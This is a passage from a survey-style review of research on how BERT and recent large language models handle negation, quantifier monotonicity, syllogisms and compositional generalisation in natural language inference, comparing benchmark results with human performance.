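Adding MultiNLI also made BERT worse at depths it had not seen. When BERT was trained on generated sentences of depths 1 and 2, the drop at depth 3 was smaller than the variation between runs, but the drops at depths 4 and 5 were over eight points, about twice the standard deviation. Accuracy at depth 5 was 41.2%, which is below chance. Yanaka and colleagues found that, with MultiNLI in the mixture, models tended to switch to the wrong answer when a valid hypothesis contained a phrase that was not in the premise. A word-overlap shortcut would cause this kind of error. BERT may have used such a shortcut, learned from MultiNLI, when sentences were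 too deep for it to apply what it had learned about quantifiers.

### New words are easier than new structures

These failures are compatible with the MoNLI results that Geiger and colleagues reported in the same year. BERT scored 90.0% there on negated pairs whose nouns were missing from its fine-tuning data, but the sentence structure was familiar. The failures occurred when Yanaka and colleagues kept the words and changed the structure. After a little extra training, BERT passed their first test, which used a familiar structure, as MoNLI did.

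The nouns in MoNLI were also new only relative to the fine-tuning data. Words such as "dog" and "building" had appeared many times in BERT's pretraining data, so BERT could use what it had already learned about them. Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020) tested models without this advantage in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*. They trained four sentence encoders from scratch on an artificial language, then tested them with nouns and verbs the encoders had never seen.

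Each sentence in this language has a quantifier, a noun and a verb, and may also have modifiers and a negation. Each pair of sentences has one of seven labels for how they are related, instead of the usual three. On new sentences made from known words, all four models scored between 93% and 97%.

Some sentence pairs with new words can still be labelled from the grammar alone. A reader doesn't need to know what "blicket" or "wug" means to see that "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug" are exact opposites, so one must be true and the other false. After training on about 52,000 pairs, the four models labelled such opposites correctly 24%, 56%, 73% and 91% of the time. They did much better on several other relations, so new words alone did not cause the errors.

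With about nine times as much training data, scores on opposites ranged from 74% to 86%. They still varied widely depending on which invented words were used, although the choice of words could not affect the correct answer. The standard deviation between groups of words was 12 to 18 points, compared with about one point on the ordinary test.

Goodwin and colleagues also swapped the two sentences in pairs that a model had labelled correctly. Opposites are still opposites in either order, but after the smaller training run the models correctly labelled only 57% to 67% of the swapped pairs. The team concluded that, in these models, the meaning of words such as "all" and "not" varied with the surrounding words.

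Part of the difficulty with opposites may come from a shortage of training examples. The team balanced the nouns and verbs in the training set but could not also balance the seven labels, so some relations were rarer than others. The imbalance would not explain why accuracy depended on which invented words a pair contained.

New words therefore aren't always easy, even in a familiar structure. They seem to have been easier for BERT because it had learned something about them in pre-training. BERT had also seen plenty of relative clauses and opening adverbs in pre-training, but that did not help it apply its newly learned rule to sentences containing them.

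### Longer and shorter chains of premises

Recent experiments still test new combinations separately from greater depth. One experiment in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) draws its training and test expressions at random from the same generator, so it tests whether models can handle new combinations, but not whether they can handle expressions deeper than those they were trained on.

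Two studies from 2025 trained models on arguments of many lengths but left out either the shortest or the longest. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, 2025) used syllogisms built from invented words. A model received about 40 statements, such as "All a are b", and a conclusion that followed from some of them. In the main task, premise selection, it had to pick exactly the statements needed to prove the conclusion. Many proofs contain a chain, such as "all a are b, all b are c, all c are d", which proves all a are d. In a second task, the model had to find a statement that would follow if the conclusion were false but that contradicted the known statements.

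Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning*, used the premise-selection task with three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model. The two studies share some authors, so they are not fully independent. Both studies left the five shortest or five longest lengths of each type of syllogism out of training. The table shows accuracy on the short and long proofs after training on all lengths and after training without those lengths.

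| Fine-tuned model and task | Short, all lengths in training | Short, left out | Long, all lengths in training | Long, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, premise selection | 99 | 84 | 79 | 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, premise selection | 98 | 76 | 83 | 82 |
| FLAN-T5, contradiction | 99 | 67 | 76 | 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, contradiction | 98 | 85 | 88 | 86 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, premise selection | 91 | 57 | 81 | 64 |
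| Qwen-2.5 3B, premise selection | 95 | 72 | 91 | 77 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, premise selection | 97 | 71 | 94 | 81 |

Leaving out the short proofs lowered scores more than leaving out the long ones in every row, which is surprising because every model found short proofs easier when training included them. The results are still far better than BERT's 50% in 2020. Picking the right handful of statements from 40 by luck is almost impossible, so a score of 57% to 85% means the models could apply much of what they had learned to shorter proofs. Training on a range of lengths may have helped, although the models and the task also differed.

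Vargas Guzmán and colleagues conclude that language models lack "true compositionality", meaning the ability to extract the simple rules in a complex argument and apply them separately. Their error analysis suggests this is too strong. GPT-4o-mini often found a valid proof of a short conclusion but added unnecessary statements. If these answers counted as correct, its premise-selection score would rise by about nine points on the short proofs and by 26 points on the shortest ones.

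Bertolazzi and colleagues found a similar bias towards the proof lengths seen in training. When the ordinary fine-tuned 7B model failed on unfamiliar short proofs, 28% of its wrong answers were valid but too long. When it failed on unfamiliar long ones, 90% left out at least one necessary statement.

Accuracy also depended on the type of argument. On plain chains of "all" statements, GPT-4o-mini scored 89% on the short proofs that its training had left out. But it scored only 20% on the type that runs "all a are b, all c are d, some a are not d, so some b are not c", compared with 91% when training included short proofs. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the models confused this type with another whose conclusion has the same form, and then made up the premises the other type would need.

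Models did better when shown how to solve similar problems. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained Qwen models to solve syllogisms, giving them three solved examples of the same type with each problem. With examples of familiar lengths, the 7B model scored 76% on unfamiliar short proofs and 90% on unfamiliar long ones. With examples of the tested lengths, its scores rose to 83% and 97%, though short proofs remained harder.

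A fine-tuned model can also appear to learn a syllogism by learning which words go together. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on simple syllogisms scored somewhat above chance. One suggested reason is that a model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may learn to associate X with Z, which happens to give the right conclusion. If "some" replaces "all", the same association gives a conclusion that does not follow.

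### When the training data leave the rule open

Fu and Frank (2023), in *SETI*, tested six pre-trained models on inferences that combine two steps. "He realizes a boy is jumping into the water" entails "A kid is jumping into the water", because people can only realise things that are true, and a boy is a kid. If either step fails, the whole inference fails. In their hardest test, the training data included only sentence pairs in which both steps worked or both failed.

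| Premise | Hypothesis | First step | Second step | Correct label | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He realizes a boy is jumping | A kid is jumping | valid | valid | entailment | training |
| He hopes a woman is smiling | A man is smiling | invalid | invalid | non-entailment | training |
| He realizes a woman is smiling | A man is smiling | valid | invalid | non-entailment | test |
| He hopes a boy is jumping | A kid is jumping | invalid | valid | non-entailment | test |

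All six models scored about 50% on the test. This is weak evidence that they lacked systematicity, because the training data do not determine the correct test labels. A model could label every training pair correctly by looking only at the verb, or only at the change from "boy" to "kid". With either shortcut, it would get one kind of test pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50% if both kinds were equally common. Fu and Frank expected the task to be intractable. In an easier version, the training data included all four combinations of valid and invalid steps, and the models did nearly as well on new pairings as on pairings they had seen.

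Fu and Frank then gave the models a few examples of the missing combinations. Two were enough for most models to improve drastically on the hardest test. But every pair in that test is labelled non-entailment, as were the added examples, so the models may only have learned to give that answer more often.

Another of their tests avoids this problem because it contains both labels. The models learned the two steps from separate examples and then had to combine them. ALBERT and RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT, almost solved the test without seeing any combined examples, and most of the others improved significantly after seeing four.

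## Do large language models still fail these tests?

Most of the experiments so far used models trained on labelled NLI pairs. A large language model such as GPT-4 learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and usually gets further training in following instructions. Researchers test it by describing the task in a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt adds some solved examples. Researchers can also ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, which newer "reasoning models" do by default.

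A wrong answer from a prompted large model is harder to interpret than one from a model trained on MultiNLI. Yanaka and colleagues could count the downward inferences in MultiNLI, but few developers publish the training data of their large models, so outsiders can't check whether a pattern was missing. A prompted model may also never have learned what SNLI or MultiNLI means by "neutral" and "contradiction", so it could reason correctly and still disagree with the labels.

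A low score on an old public test is easier to trust than a high one. HANS, MED and the suite by Naik and colleagues have been public since 2018 or 2019, so a model's training data may contain the test pairs and their labels, a problem called contamination. A model that has memorised the answers can pass without following any rule, but contamination is unlikely to cause a failure.

### Do the old benchmarks still separate strong models from weak ones?

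In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on five NLI benchmarks, including SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three models from Mistral. All were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The team turned each pair into a multiple-choice question and took the letter the model rated most probable as its answer, so the models had no chance to reason first.

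With no solved examples in the prompt, every model did poorly on all the benchmarks except one about choosing the likelier explanation of an event. A single example raised accuracy greatly, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. Since one example can hardly teach a model to draw inferences, it probably showed the model what the task was. A zero-shot failure may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's ability, at least for base models.

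With examples in the prompt, larger models beat smaller ones on nearly all the benchmarks. The best scores on some were between 80% and 90%, but no model scored above 70% on Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote to fool earlier models. The team also trained two models. The 8-billion-parameter model was still at chance on SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS after two trillion tokens of text, while the 70-billion-parameter model started to improve much sooner.

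Madaan and colleagues had trained these two models themselves, so they could search the training data for the test pairs. They measured how much of each pair lay in sequences of eight tokens that also occurred in the training text, then compared scores with and without the overlapping pairs. The scores on SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS hardly changed, and they found almost no overlap for HANS.

This is reassuring about those two models, but it provides little evidence about models trained on other data. The check is also weak for HANS. A sentence like "The doctors visited the lawyer" has fewer than eight tokens, so the check would miss an exact copy unless the surrounding text matched as well.

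The team then looked at 40 of the largest Llama model's errors on MultiNLI and found all of them open to interpretation. One premise says that you could annex Cuba but that the Cubans wouldn't like it, and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." The official label is "contradiction", but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people. At this level of accuracy, further gains on MultiNLI may only mean closer agreement with disputed labels, and they are still a poor guide to how a model handles rare constructions.

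### GPT-4 on HANS and the tautologies

Yuan and colleagues ran the older stress tests on eight chat models from 2023, including GPT-4, Google's Gemini-Pro and three sizes of Llama 2. They used 3,000 pairs from MultiNLI and 3,000 for each of the three heuristics in HANS. For a negation test, they added one of six clauses, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each MultiNLI hypothesis. Their four prompts included either three solved examples or none, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

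The table gives zero-shot accuracy. The HANS columns cover only the pairs on which the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

| Model and prompt | MultiNLI | HANS, lexical overlap | HANS, subsequence | HANS, constituent | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 81.3 | 100.0 | 61.3 | 94.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemini-Pro, direct answer | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 |
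| Gemini-Pro, step by step | 72.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, direct answer | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, step by step | 60.3 | 69.7 | 44.7 | 25.3 | 56.6 |

GPT-4 did far better on HANS than the 2019 BERT, which scored between 4% and 16% on these three kinds of pair. GPT-4 also accepted at least 94% of the valid inferences in each part, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything. It closed the gap on lexical overlap completely. Contamination could have contributed, but a model that had memorised HANS should have done about equally well on all three parts.

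The negation test was barely easier for GPT-4 than for BERT. GPT-4 lost 31 points when the extra clause was added, about as many as BERT lost on the original version. Some of the loss may be due to the wording of the clauses. Two of the six, "nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change", are not logical truths, and a careful reader could refuse to accept them without evidence. This would turn an entailment into a neutral pair but would not change the other labels. A third of the pairs are entailments, and about a third of those contain one of the two doubtful clauses, so they could account for at most about 11 of the 31 points.

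The kind of error also changed. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often when the clause was added. GPT-4 may have had the simple link between "not" and "contradiction" that researchers had expected but not found in the encoders of 2018 or in BERT. But negation can't be the only cause of the errors, because GPT-4's accuracy also fell to 67.4% when the team added harmless phrases like "and red is red" five times.

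Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces the use of shortcuts. Its effect on GPT-4 was mixed. Reasoning raised the model's score on the constituent pairs by 14 points but lowered it on the subsequence pairs by 12. On the negation test, reasoning helped most when combined with solved examples. GPT-4 then scored 67.3%, and the loss shrank to about 16 points.

Written reasoning can contain the same mistake as a quick answer. Gemini-Pro had to judge whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails that the professor recommended the bankers. It wrote that the hypothesis restated the premise, and so answered "entailment". The team tried to measure such faults by using an NLI model to check for contradictions between the reasoning steps. By this measure, only 11.3% of GPT-4's explanations were consistent on the overlap pairs where it got every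 answer right. It seems more likely that the measure is unreliable than that nearly all those explanations contradicted themselves.

Given three solved examples and no reasoning, the smallest version of Llama 2 rejected 75.3% of the invalid overlap inferences, while the largest rejected only 3.6%. The largest also accepted all the valid ones, so it was answering "entailment" almost every time. When the prompt asked for reasoning instead of giving examples, the largest version rejected 69.7% of the invalid inferences.

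### Does size help with negation?

Studies disagree on whether larger models handle negation better. In 2023, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, by Hasan, Greff and Grissom, reports that Truong's team found larger models did no better, and sometimes worse, and that only training models to follow instructions eased the problem.

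Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, came to the opposite conclusion. They tested nine Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models, all trained to follow instructions, with between 1.5 billion and 123 billion parameters. They took pairs from SNLI and from FEVER, a dataset for checking facts against Wikipedia, and made a second version of each with the main verb of the hypothesis negated. They left out neutral pairs so that negating the hypothesis always reversed the answer. The models had to complete "The answer is:" with "True" or "False", so they could not write out any reasoning first.

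Every model scored above chance. Within each family, the gap between plain and negated hypotheses shrank as models grew, except for the middle-sized Llama and Mistral models on SNLI. The team suggests that earlier models may have looked worse partly because they were free to answer in the wrong format.

The models handled negation well on FEVER, but even the large ones had trouble with it on SNLI. Vrabcová and colleagues attribute this to SNLI's short premises, which require more common sense to interpret. The labels may also be part of the problem. Suppose a caption describes people sitting down, and an SNLI worker wrote "There is someone jumping" as a false statement about it. The negated version, "There isn't anyone jumping", is then labelled as following from the caption, although somebody outside the photograph could be jumping. A model that applied a strict standard of entailment would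 be marked wrong on this pair.

The test is also less demanding than a monotonicity probe. A model only has to recognise that "not" reverses the truth of the hypothesis, without working out whether "dogs" in "no dogs" can be replaced with a more general or a more specific term.

Arguments that allow exceptions, such as inferring that a particular bird flies because birds generally do, provide similar evidence. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with overall scores above 90% mostly handled negation well too, with or without solved examples, while weaker models varied widely. However, versions of GPT-4o scored at or below chance on three patterns involving negation when given no examples, despite high overall scores.

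### Asking what is not the capital of Spain

Newer models can still make errors with negation when they have to produce their own answer. Yoon and colleagues measured how often this happens by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks on facts, logic and images, which gave 105,048 examples. A model that correctly answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain should name something else when asked what is not the capital.

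| Model | Correct on the original question | Repeated the same answer under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 |

The last column includes only questions the model first answered correctly. Among the Gemma models, larger models repeated their original answer steadily less often, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both commercial models from 2026, did no better than the largest Gemma. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

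One possible reason is that people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as an error and answer the more common question. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but such questions can still be unusual. The section describing the evaluation gives no reasoning setting for the two commercial models, so the results can't show whether these models would make the same mistake after reasoning through the question.

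### Direction and quantifiers

A model that understands an inference should give compatible answers when the premise and hypothesis are swapped. Larraya, Altuna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessing Logical Coherence of LLMs via Fine-Grained NLI*, using pairs of phrases that differ only slightly. They found that transformers of three different designs often failed. One of their measures separates consistency from correctness, because a model's two answers can be compatible even when both are wrong.

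Wang (2025), in *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning*, tested language models for a bias towards upward or downward quantifiers. "More than half" is upward in its second argument, and "less than half" is downward. Each prompt gave 20 solved examples. In one, Alice owns 17 of 74 houses, and the answer to whether this is "the desired quantity" is "Yes". The model had to infer from these examples whether "the desired quantity" meant more or less than some fraction, then judge a new case. In a second version, the question stated the quantity explicitly.

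Wang tested two instruction-trained OLMo 2 models and K2, all with published training data. Each model's answer was whichever of "Yes" and "No" it gave the higher probability, with no reasoning beforehand. The table averages the scores for five fractions, from one half to one sixth. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | "More than", hidden | "Less than", hidden | "More than", stated | "Less than", stated |
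|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 77 | 43 | 84 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 90 | 56 | 94 | 91 |
| K2 65B | 91 | 84 | 93 | 93 |

When the quantity was hidden, both OLMo models did about 33 points worse on "less than", so the larger model had not closed the gap. Stating the quantity nearly removed the gap. Wang concludes that the models have a hidden bias towards upward quantifiers, and suggests that "less than" is harder because it contains a concealed negation.

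A simpler explanation is that the phrase "the desired quantity" influenced the models. People who want boxes usually want enough of them, so the phrase suggests that having many counts as success. This would explain why the models did badly when the hidden rule was "less than" and recovered when the question replaced the phrase. Repeating the experiment with a neutral label, such as an invented word, would help decide between the two explanations.

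The experiment tests whether a model can pick up a quantity from examples, not whether it knows which inferences the quantity allows. The scores for stated quantities show that all three models understood "less than a third" quite well, but a model can understand the phrase and still not recognise that it reverses an inference.

### The worse of two accuracies

Many of these tests have only two possible answers, and a model biased towards one of them can look better than it is. On a test with 80 valid inferences, where the correct answer is "Yes", and 20 invalid ones, where it is "No", a model that always answers "Yes" scores 80%. A model that gets 60 of the valid inferences and 15 of the invalid ones right scores only 75%, although it is the only one of the two that can tell valid inferences from invalid ones.

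Hasan and colleagues propose a measure that would expose the first model. They calculate accuracy separately for items where "Yes" is correct and items where "No" is correct, then report the lower of the two, which they call the competence floor. In the example, the first model scores 100% and 0%, so its floor is 0%. The second scores 75% on both, so its floor is 75%. Random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50% on each group, whatever the proportion of "Yes" and "No" items.

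Given three solved examples, the largest Llama 2 got 100% of the valid overlap inferences in HANS right but only 3.6% of the invalid ones. It nearly always gave the same answer, but its 52% average alone would look like guessing.

In July 2026, Hasan and colleagues used the measure on 29 models and 14,320 prompts about the words "probably", "might" and "must". They gave no solved examples and scored the first word of the answer. They turned reasoning off where possible and otherwise set it to the lowest level. Half of the questions were negated, as in the table, where the conclusion is always that Savir will probably be at the party.

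| Premise | Question | Answer counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Savir must be at the party | Is it true that he probably will be? | Yes |
| Savir must be at the party | Is it false that he probably will be? | No |
| Savir might be at the party | Is it true that he probably will be? | No |
| Savir might be at the party | Is it false that he probably will be? | Yes |

Accuracy on "Yes" items is the average of the first and last rows, and accuracy on "No" items is the average of the middle two. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 50%. The next table gives six examples. Its last column uses only the questions without negation (the first and third rows above).

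| Model | Overall accuracy | "Yes" items | "No" items | Floor | Floor without negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8 | 67.5 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 57.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6 | 45.5 | 79.9 | 45.5 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 44.5 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 54.8 | 93.8 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 3.0 |

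Neither Qwen 3 0.6B nor Llama 3.1 8B would be useful for this task. Qwen answered "Yes" to almost everything, which its overall accuracy of 54.8% hid. Llama had no such preference but was close to guessing on every kind of item.

The low floors of the strongest models are less convincing, because the expected answer in the last row of the question table is doubtful. If Savir might be at the party, it doesn't follow that he probably will be, or that it's false that he probably will be, so a careful reasoner could answer "No" to both questions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24.8% on this kind of item, which brought its floor down to 57.0%. Without the negated questions, its floor would have been 87.0%.

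Asking whether it is "invalid to conclude" that Savir will probably come avoids the difficulty, because the inference is invalid. This is one of the benchmark's five wordings. Gemma 4 31B scored 100%, to the nearest point, on questions that ask whether a conclusion is valid or invalid, but it got half of the questions wrong when they began "Does it follow" or "Does it not follow".

The second phrase has a separate problem, because in English "Does it not follow that …?" often invites the listener to agree that it does follow. Hasan and colleagues tested this by comparing "Is it incorrect that …?" with "Is it not correct that …?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with the first wording and 17.5% with the second. A score that far below chance means that the model consistently treated the second wording as "Is it correct that …?", as many people might.

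Hasan and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and point out that ten of the 29 models beat 50% even without negated questions, about as many as before. The finding that most models have a strong answer bias therefore holds. But none of the 15 models with roughly eight billion parameters or fewer passed on the full measure, while nine of the other 14 did. The paper's claim that state-of-the-art models can't both accept valid inferences and reject invalid ones is too strong for Gemma 4 31B, which got about 98% of each right when the questions had no negation.

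Another of their findings has a similar weakness. From "it is probable that Savir will be there" and "it is probable that Ashwin will be there", it doesn't follow that both probably will. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this inference 96% of the time, but only 56% of the time when the two premises said that Savir would probably attend an event and would probably give a presentation. Hasan and colleagues treat the two versions as logically the same. But someone who gives a presentation at an event has to attend it, so the conclusion is reasonable in the second version.

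One of the simplest inferences in the benchmark provides better evidence against the newer models. If Savir and Ashwin will probably both be at the party, then Savir will probably be there. This is an upward inference, because it drops a condition. In questions without negation, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always accepted it. GPT-5.4-mini accepted it only 23% of the time when the question was about the first person named, and 66% of the time when it was about the second. The order of the names doesn't affect whether the inference is valid, and no ambiguity in the question explains the difference.

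The benchmark also contains an upward inference that makes the sentence longer, from "Savir will probably attend" to "Savir will probably attend or give a presentation". Across all the models and question types, accuracy was 57.4% on this inference and 69.5% on the one that drops a person. BERT showed an extreme version of this pattern on MED in 2019. Newer models may still have some preference for shorter conclusions, although the averages include the negated questions and many small models.

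### Models that reason before answering

Most of the results above come from models that had to answer at once, so they can't be assumed to hold for the reasoning models of 2026 when those have time to work through a problem. Searches of arXiv in October 2026 found no scores for such models with reasoning switched on for MED, HANS or the suite by Naik and colleagues, though results may exist elsewhere.

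*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) reports that GPT-5, a reasoning model, got 99% to 100% of the questions right in a related test of deduction at every depth from 0 to 10, with no solved examples. In 2020, BERT's accuracy had dropped to about chance two levels beyond its training data. The two results aren't directly comparable, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what depths GPT-5's training data covered, but they make it hard to argue that language models in general break down after a few steps. On data that was not in natural language, though, Claude Opus 4.1 got only 44.5% right at depth 0, where every question had the same correct answer.

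GPT-5 also did well when the question called for a number instead of a "Yes" or "No". Hasan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, who asked the model to rate how probable various statements were and found its ratings coherent with one another. Imannezhad and colleagues used a single fixed wording, so they did not test whether rephrasing the question would change the ratings.

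When a recent model fails, its errors can look quite different from BERT's. *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions about ontologies, which are formal descriptions of categories and how they relate. If nothing in an ontology can be both a cat and a dog, and Rex is a dog, the answer to "Is Rex a cat?" is "no". When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it made 101 errors on the main set of questions. In 99 of them it answered "unknown" when the correct answer was "no", and it never confused "yes" with "no".

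BERT tended to swap the labels in downward contexts, as if it were applying the upward rule. GPT-5.4 was too cautious to draw a negative conclusion that the facts supported. Three other recent models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax 2.7, did not show this caution, although they ran under different settings. They answered 36 to 38 of 38 questions correctly, or 29 of 30 on a smaller set.

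## Are the tests fair, and would people pass them?

A wrong answer on a stress test counts against a model only if the test's label is right. Even then, the failure means less if careful people give the same wrong answer. Both objections apply more to monotonicity tests than to HANS, because readers don't always follow the monotonicity rule, even though linguists can state it exactly.

### Do people accept MED's labels?

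Three crowdworkers checked each new pair in MED. All three agreed with the calculated label for only 21.9% of the 15,339 pairs, even though Yanaka and colleagues had them first read a definition and five examples of each possible answer, including "unnatural" for sentences such as "Tom doesn't live in yes." The team removed anyone who got more than three of ten test questions wrong.

| Workers who agreed with the calculated label | Upward pairs | Downward pairs |
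|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,069 | 2,285 |
| Two | 1,814 | 2,301 |
| One | 2,295 | 1,915 |
| None | 1,998 | 1,652 |

The workers' individual votes matched the calculated label 55% of the time for downward pairs, where that label was always entailment, and 42% of the time for upward pairs, where it was always non-entailment. The paper does not report these percentages, but they follow from the table.

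People who ignored the direction of the context would accept the same share of hypotheses in both columns, so their two percentages would add up to 100% minus the share of upward pairs they called unnatural. The workers' percentages add up to 97%. The counts don't separate "unnatural" votes from wrong labels, so we can't tell how much better the workers did than people who ignored direction. The raw votes are therefore weak evidence that crowdworkers apply the rule of monotonicity.

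The team kept only pairs with full agreement, so few of the labels should be wrong. But the filter also removed every pair that people found difficult, so the workers' perfect agreement on the remaining pairs can't serve as a human score to compare with a model's.

The team also made pairs after the votes by swapping premise and hypothesis, and the paper describes no new vote on these. The crowdsourced part contains 323 upward entailments and 979 downward non-entailments, together about a third of its pairs. These must come from swaps, since no pair had either label before the swapping.

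Possible flaws in the swapped pairs can't explain BERT's failure. BERT trained on MultiNLI got about 604 of the 2,850 crowdsourced downward pairs right (21.2%). Even if all 604 were among the 1,871 entailments that the workers had checked, BERT would have scored only 32% on those.

### How people did on HANS

McCoy and colleagues tested people on the same kinds of sentences as their models. They divided HANS into 114 categories, took 20 examples from each, and collected five judgments per example on Mechanical Turk. Each person judged 57 examples and ten very easy control pairs, half of which repeated the premise as the hypothesis. The team discarded the answers of anyone who got a control pair wrong, which left 95 of the 200 people.

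These 95 people averaged 76%. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97% on one example from each category, so nearly all the labels seem to be right. But HANS is hard for people without training in linguistics. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which workers from the same marketplace scored 92% on MultiNLI. The 76% may also overstate how well the average worker would do, since the team had excluded more than half of the participants. Those excluded had spent 4.2 seconds on each example, while the others had spent 8.9.

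The crowdworkers scored 75% when the correct answer was entailment and 77% when it was non-entailment. In 2019, BERT averaged 98% and 12% on the same two kinds of template. People led BERT by about 21 points overall, but by 65 on the invalid inferences. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the overlap heuristics were unlikely to have caused the human errors, because people who used them would have accepted most of the invalid inferences.

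People may still follow a shortcut on particular constructions. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered "yes" when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. They had apparently read "Jerry played the violin" as a unit, although "the violin" is the subject of "gathered dust". Several of the HANS templates have a similar structure, and scores on those could be much lower than the 77% average.

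### Are downward contexts hard for people too?

Schlotterbeck, Ramotowska and colleagues (2020) report in *Representational complexity and pragmatics cause the monotonicity effect* that psychologists have repeatedly found that people have more difficulty with downward quantifiers, such as "fewer than half", than with upward ones, such as "more than half". They attribute the difference partly to how people represent the meaning of these quantifiers and partly to how people use them in conversation.

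In 2005, Geurts and van der Slik found that people understood sentences with two quantifiers more easily when both had the same direction than when one was upward and the other downward. Szabolcsi, Bott and McElree describe this result in *The effect of negative polarity items on inference verification*, along with earlier work by Geurts on syllogisms. Geurts had counted the steps each syllogism needs under a set of monotonicity rules, and found that people did worse on those that needed more steps. Both results suggest that something like the rule plays a part in human reasoning, although other psychologists disputed his interpretation of the syllogisms.

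*The Domains of Monotonicity Processing* measured people's errors and response times as they checked sentences with one or two downward operators against a described situation. Difficulty depended on how many times the direction reversed in the relevant part of the sentence, not on the total number of downward operators. This suggests that people take account of sentence structure. BERT showed little sign of doing so after training on HELP, since it got most of the sentences with two reversals wrong.

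Szabolcsi and colleagues tested whether words such as "ever" and "any", which occur mostly in downward contexts, help people with downward inferences. In one example, people read "Almost no campers have ever had a sunburn or caught a cold" and then judged whether it would be reasonable to say that almost no campers have caught a cold. Others saw the same sentence without "ever". If such words alert readers to a downward context, the version with "ever" should have been easier. The team found no such benefit across three experiments, and these words slowed people down in the reading tests.

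BERT, by contrast, scored about twice as high as usual on MED's downward pairs when the hypothesis contained a word of this kind. The sentences were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that BERT relied partly on individual words as signals, while people worked out the direction in some other way.

### Do shared errors excuse a model?

Someone who knows a rule can still lose track of it in a long sentence. If this happens on a share *q* of the pairs, and the person then guesses between two equally common labels, their expected accuracy is 1 − *q*/2, which never falls below 50%. By this formula, people who knew the answer to about half of the pairs and guessed the rest would average about 76%, the crowdworkers' score on HANS.

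BERT scored 2.2% on the negated MoNLI pairs, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because it consistently swapped the labels. Psychological findings about slow or careless reading therefore don't excuse that result. They are more relevant to scores near 50%, such as BERT's on very deep sentences, where a person might do badly too.

However, some of people's errors are systematic. In the MED votes, about 49% of individual answers matched the calculated label. If the votes on a pair had been independent and all pairs equally difficult, we would expect all three workers to reject the label on about 2,000 pairs, but they did so on 3,650. For many pairs, the workers must have had a common reason to reject the label, such as a nonsensical sentence, a parser mistake or an everyday reading that differs from the logical one.

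In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023), Eisape, Tessler and colleagues compared people and language models on the same syllogisms, which have two premises, such as "All artists are bakers" and "Some bakers are chemists". Within Google's PaLM 2 family, larger models reasoned more logically than both smaller models and people. But even the largest model made systematic errors, some of which matched human biases. For instance, the order in which the terms appeared affected the answers, although it makes no logical difference.

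A model could pick up such biases from text written by people. Its errors would then be evidence that it resembles its sources, but its conclusions would still be invalid. Pointing out that people make the same errors is a good reply to the claim that a model falls short of human ability, but it doesn't help to show that the model follows the rule.

### Do words like "no" divide annotators?

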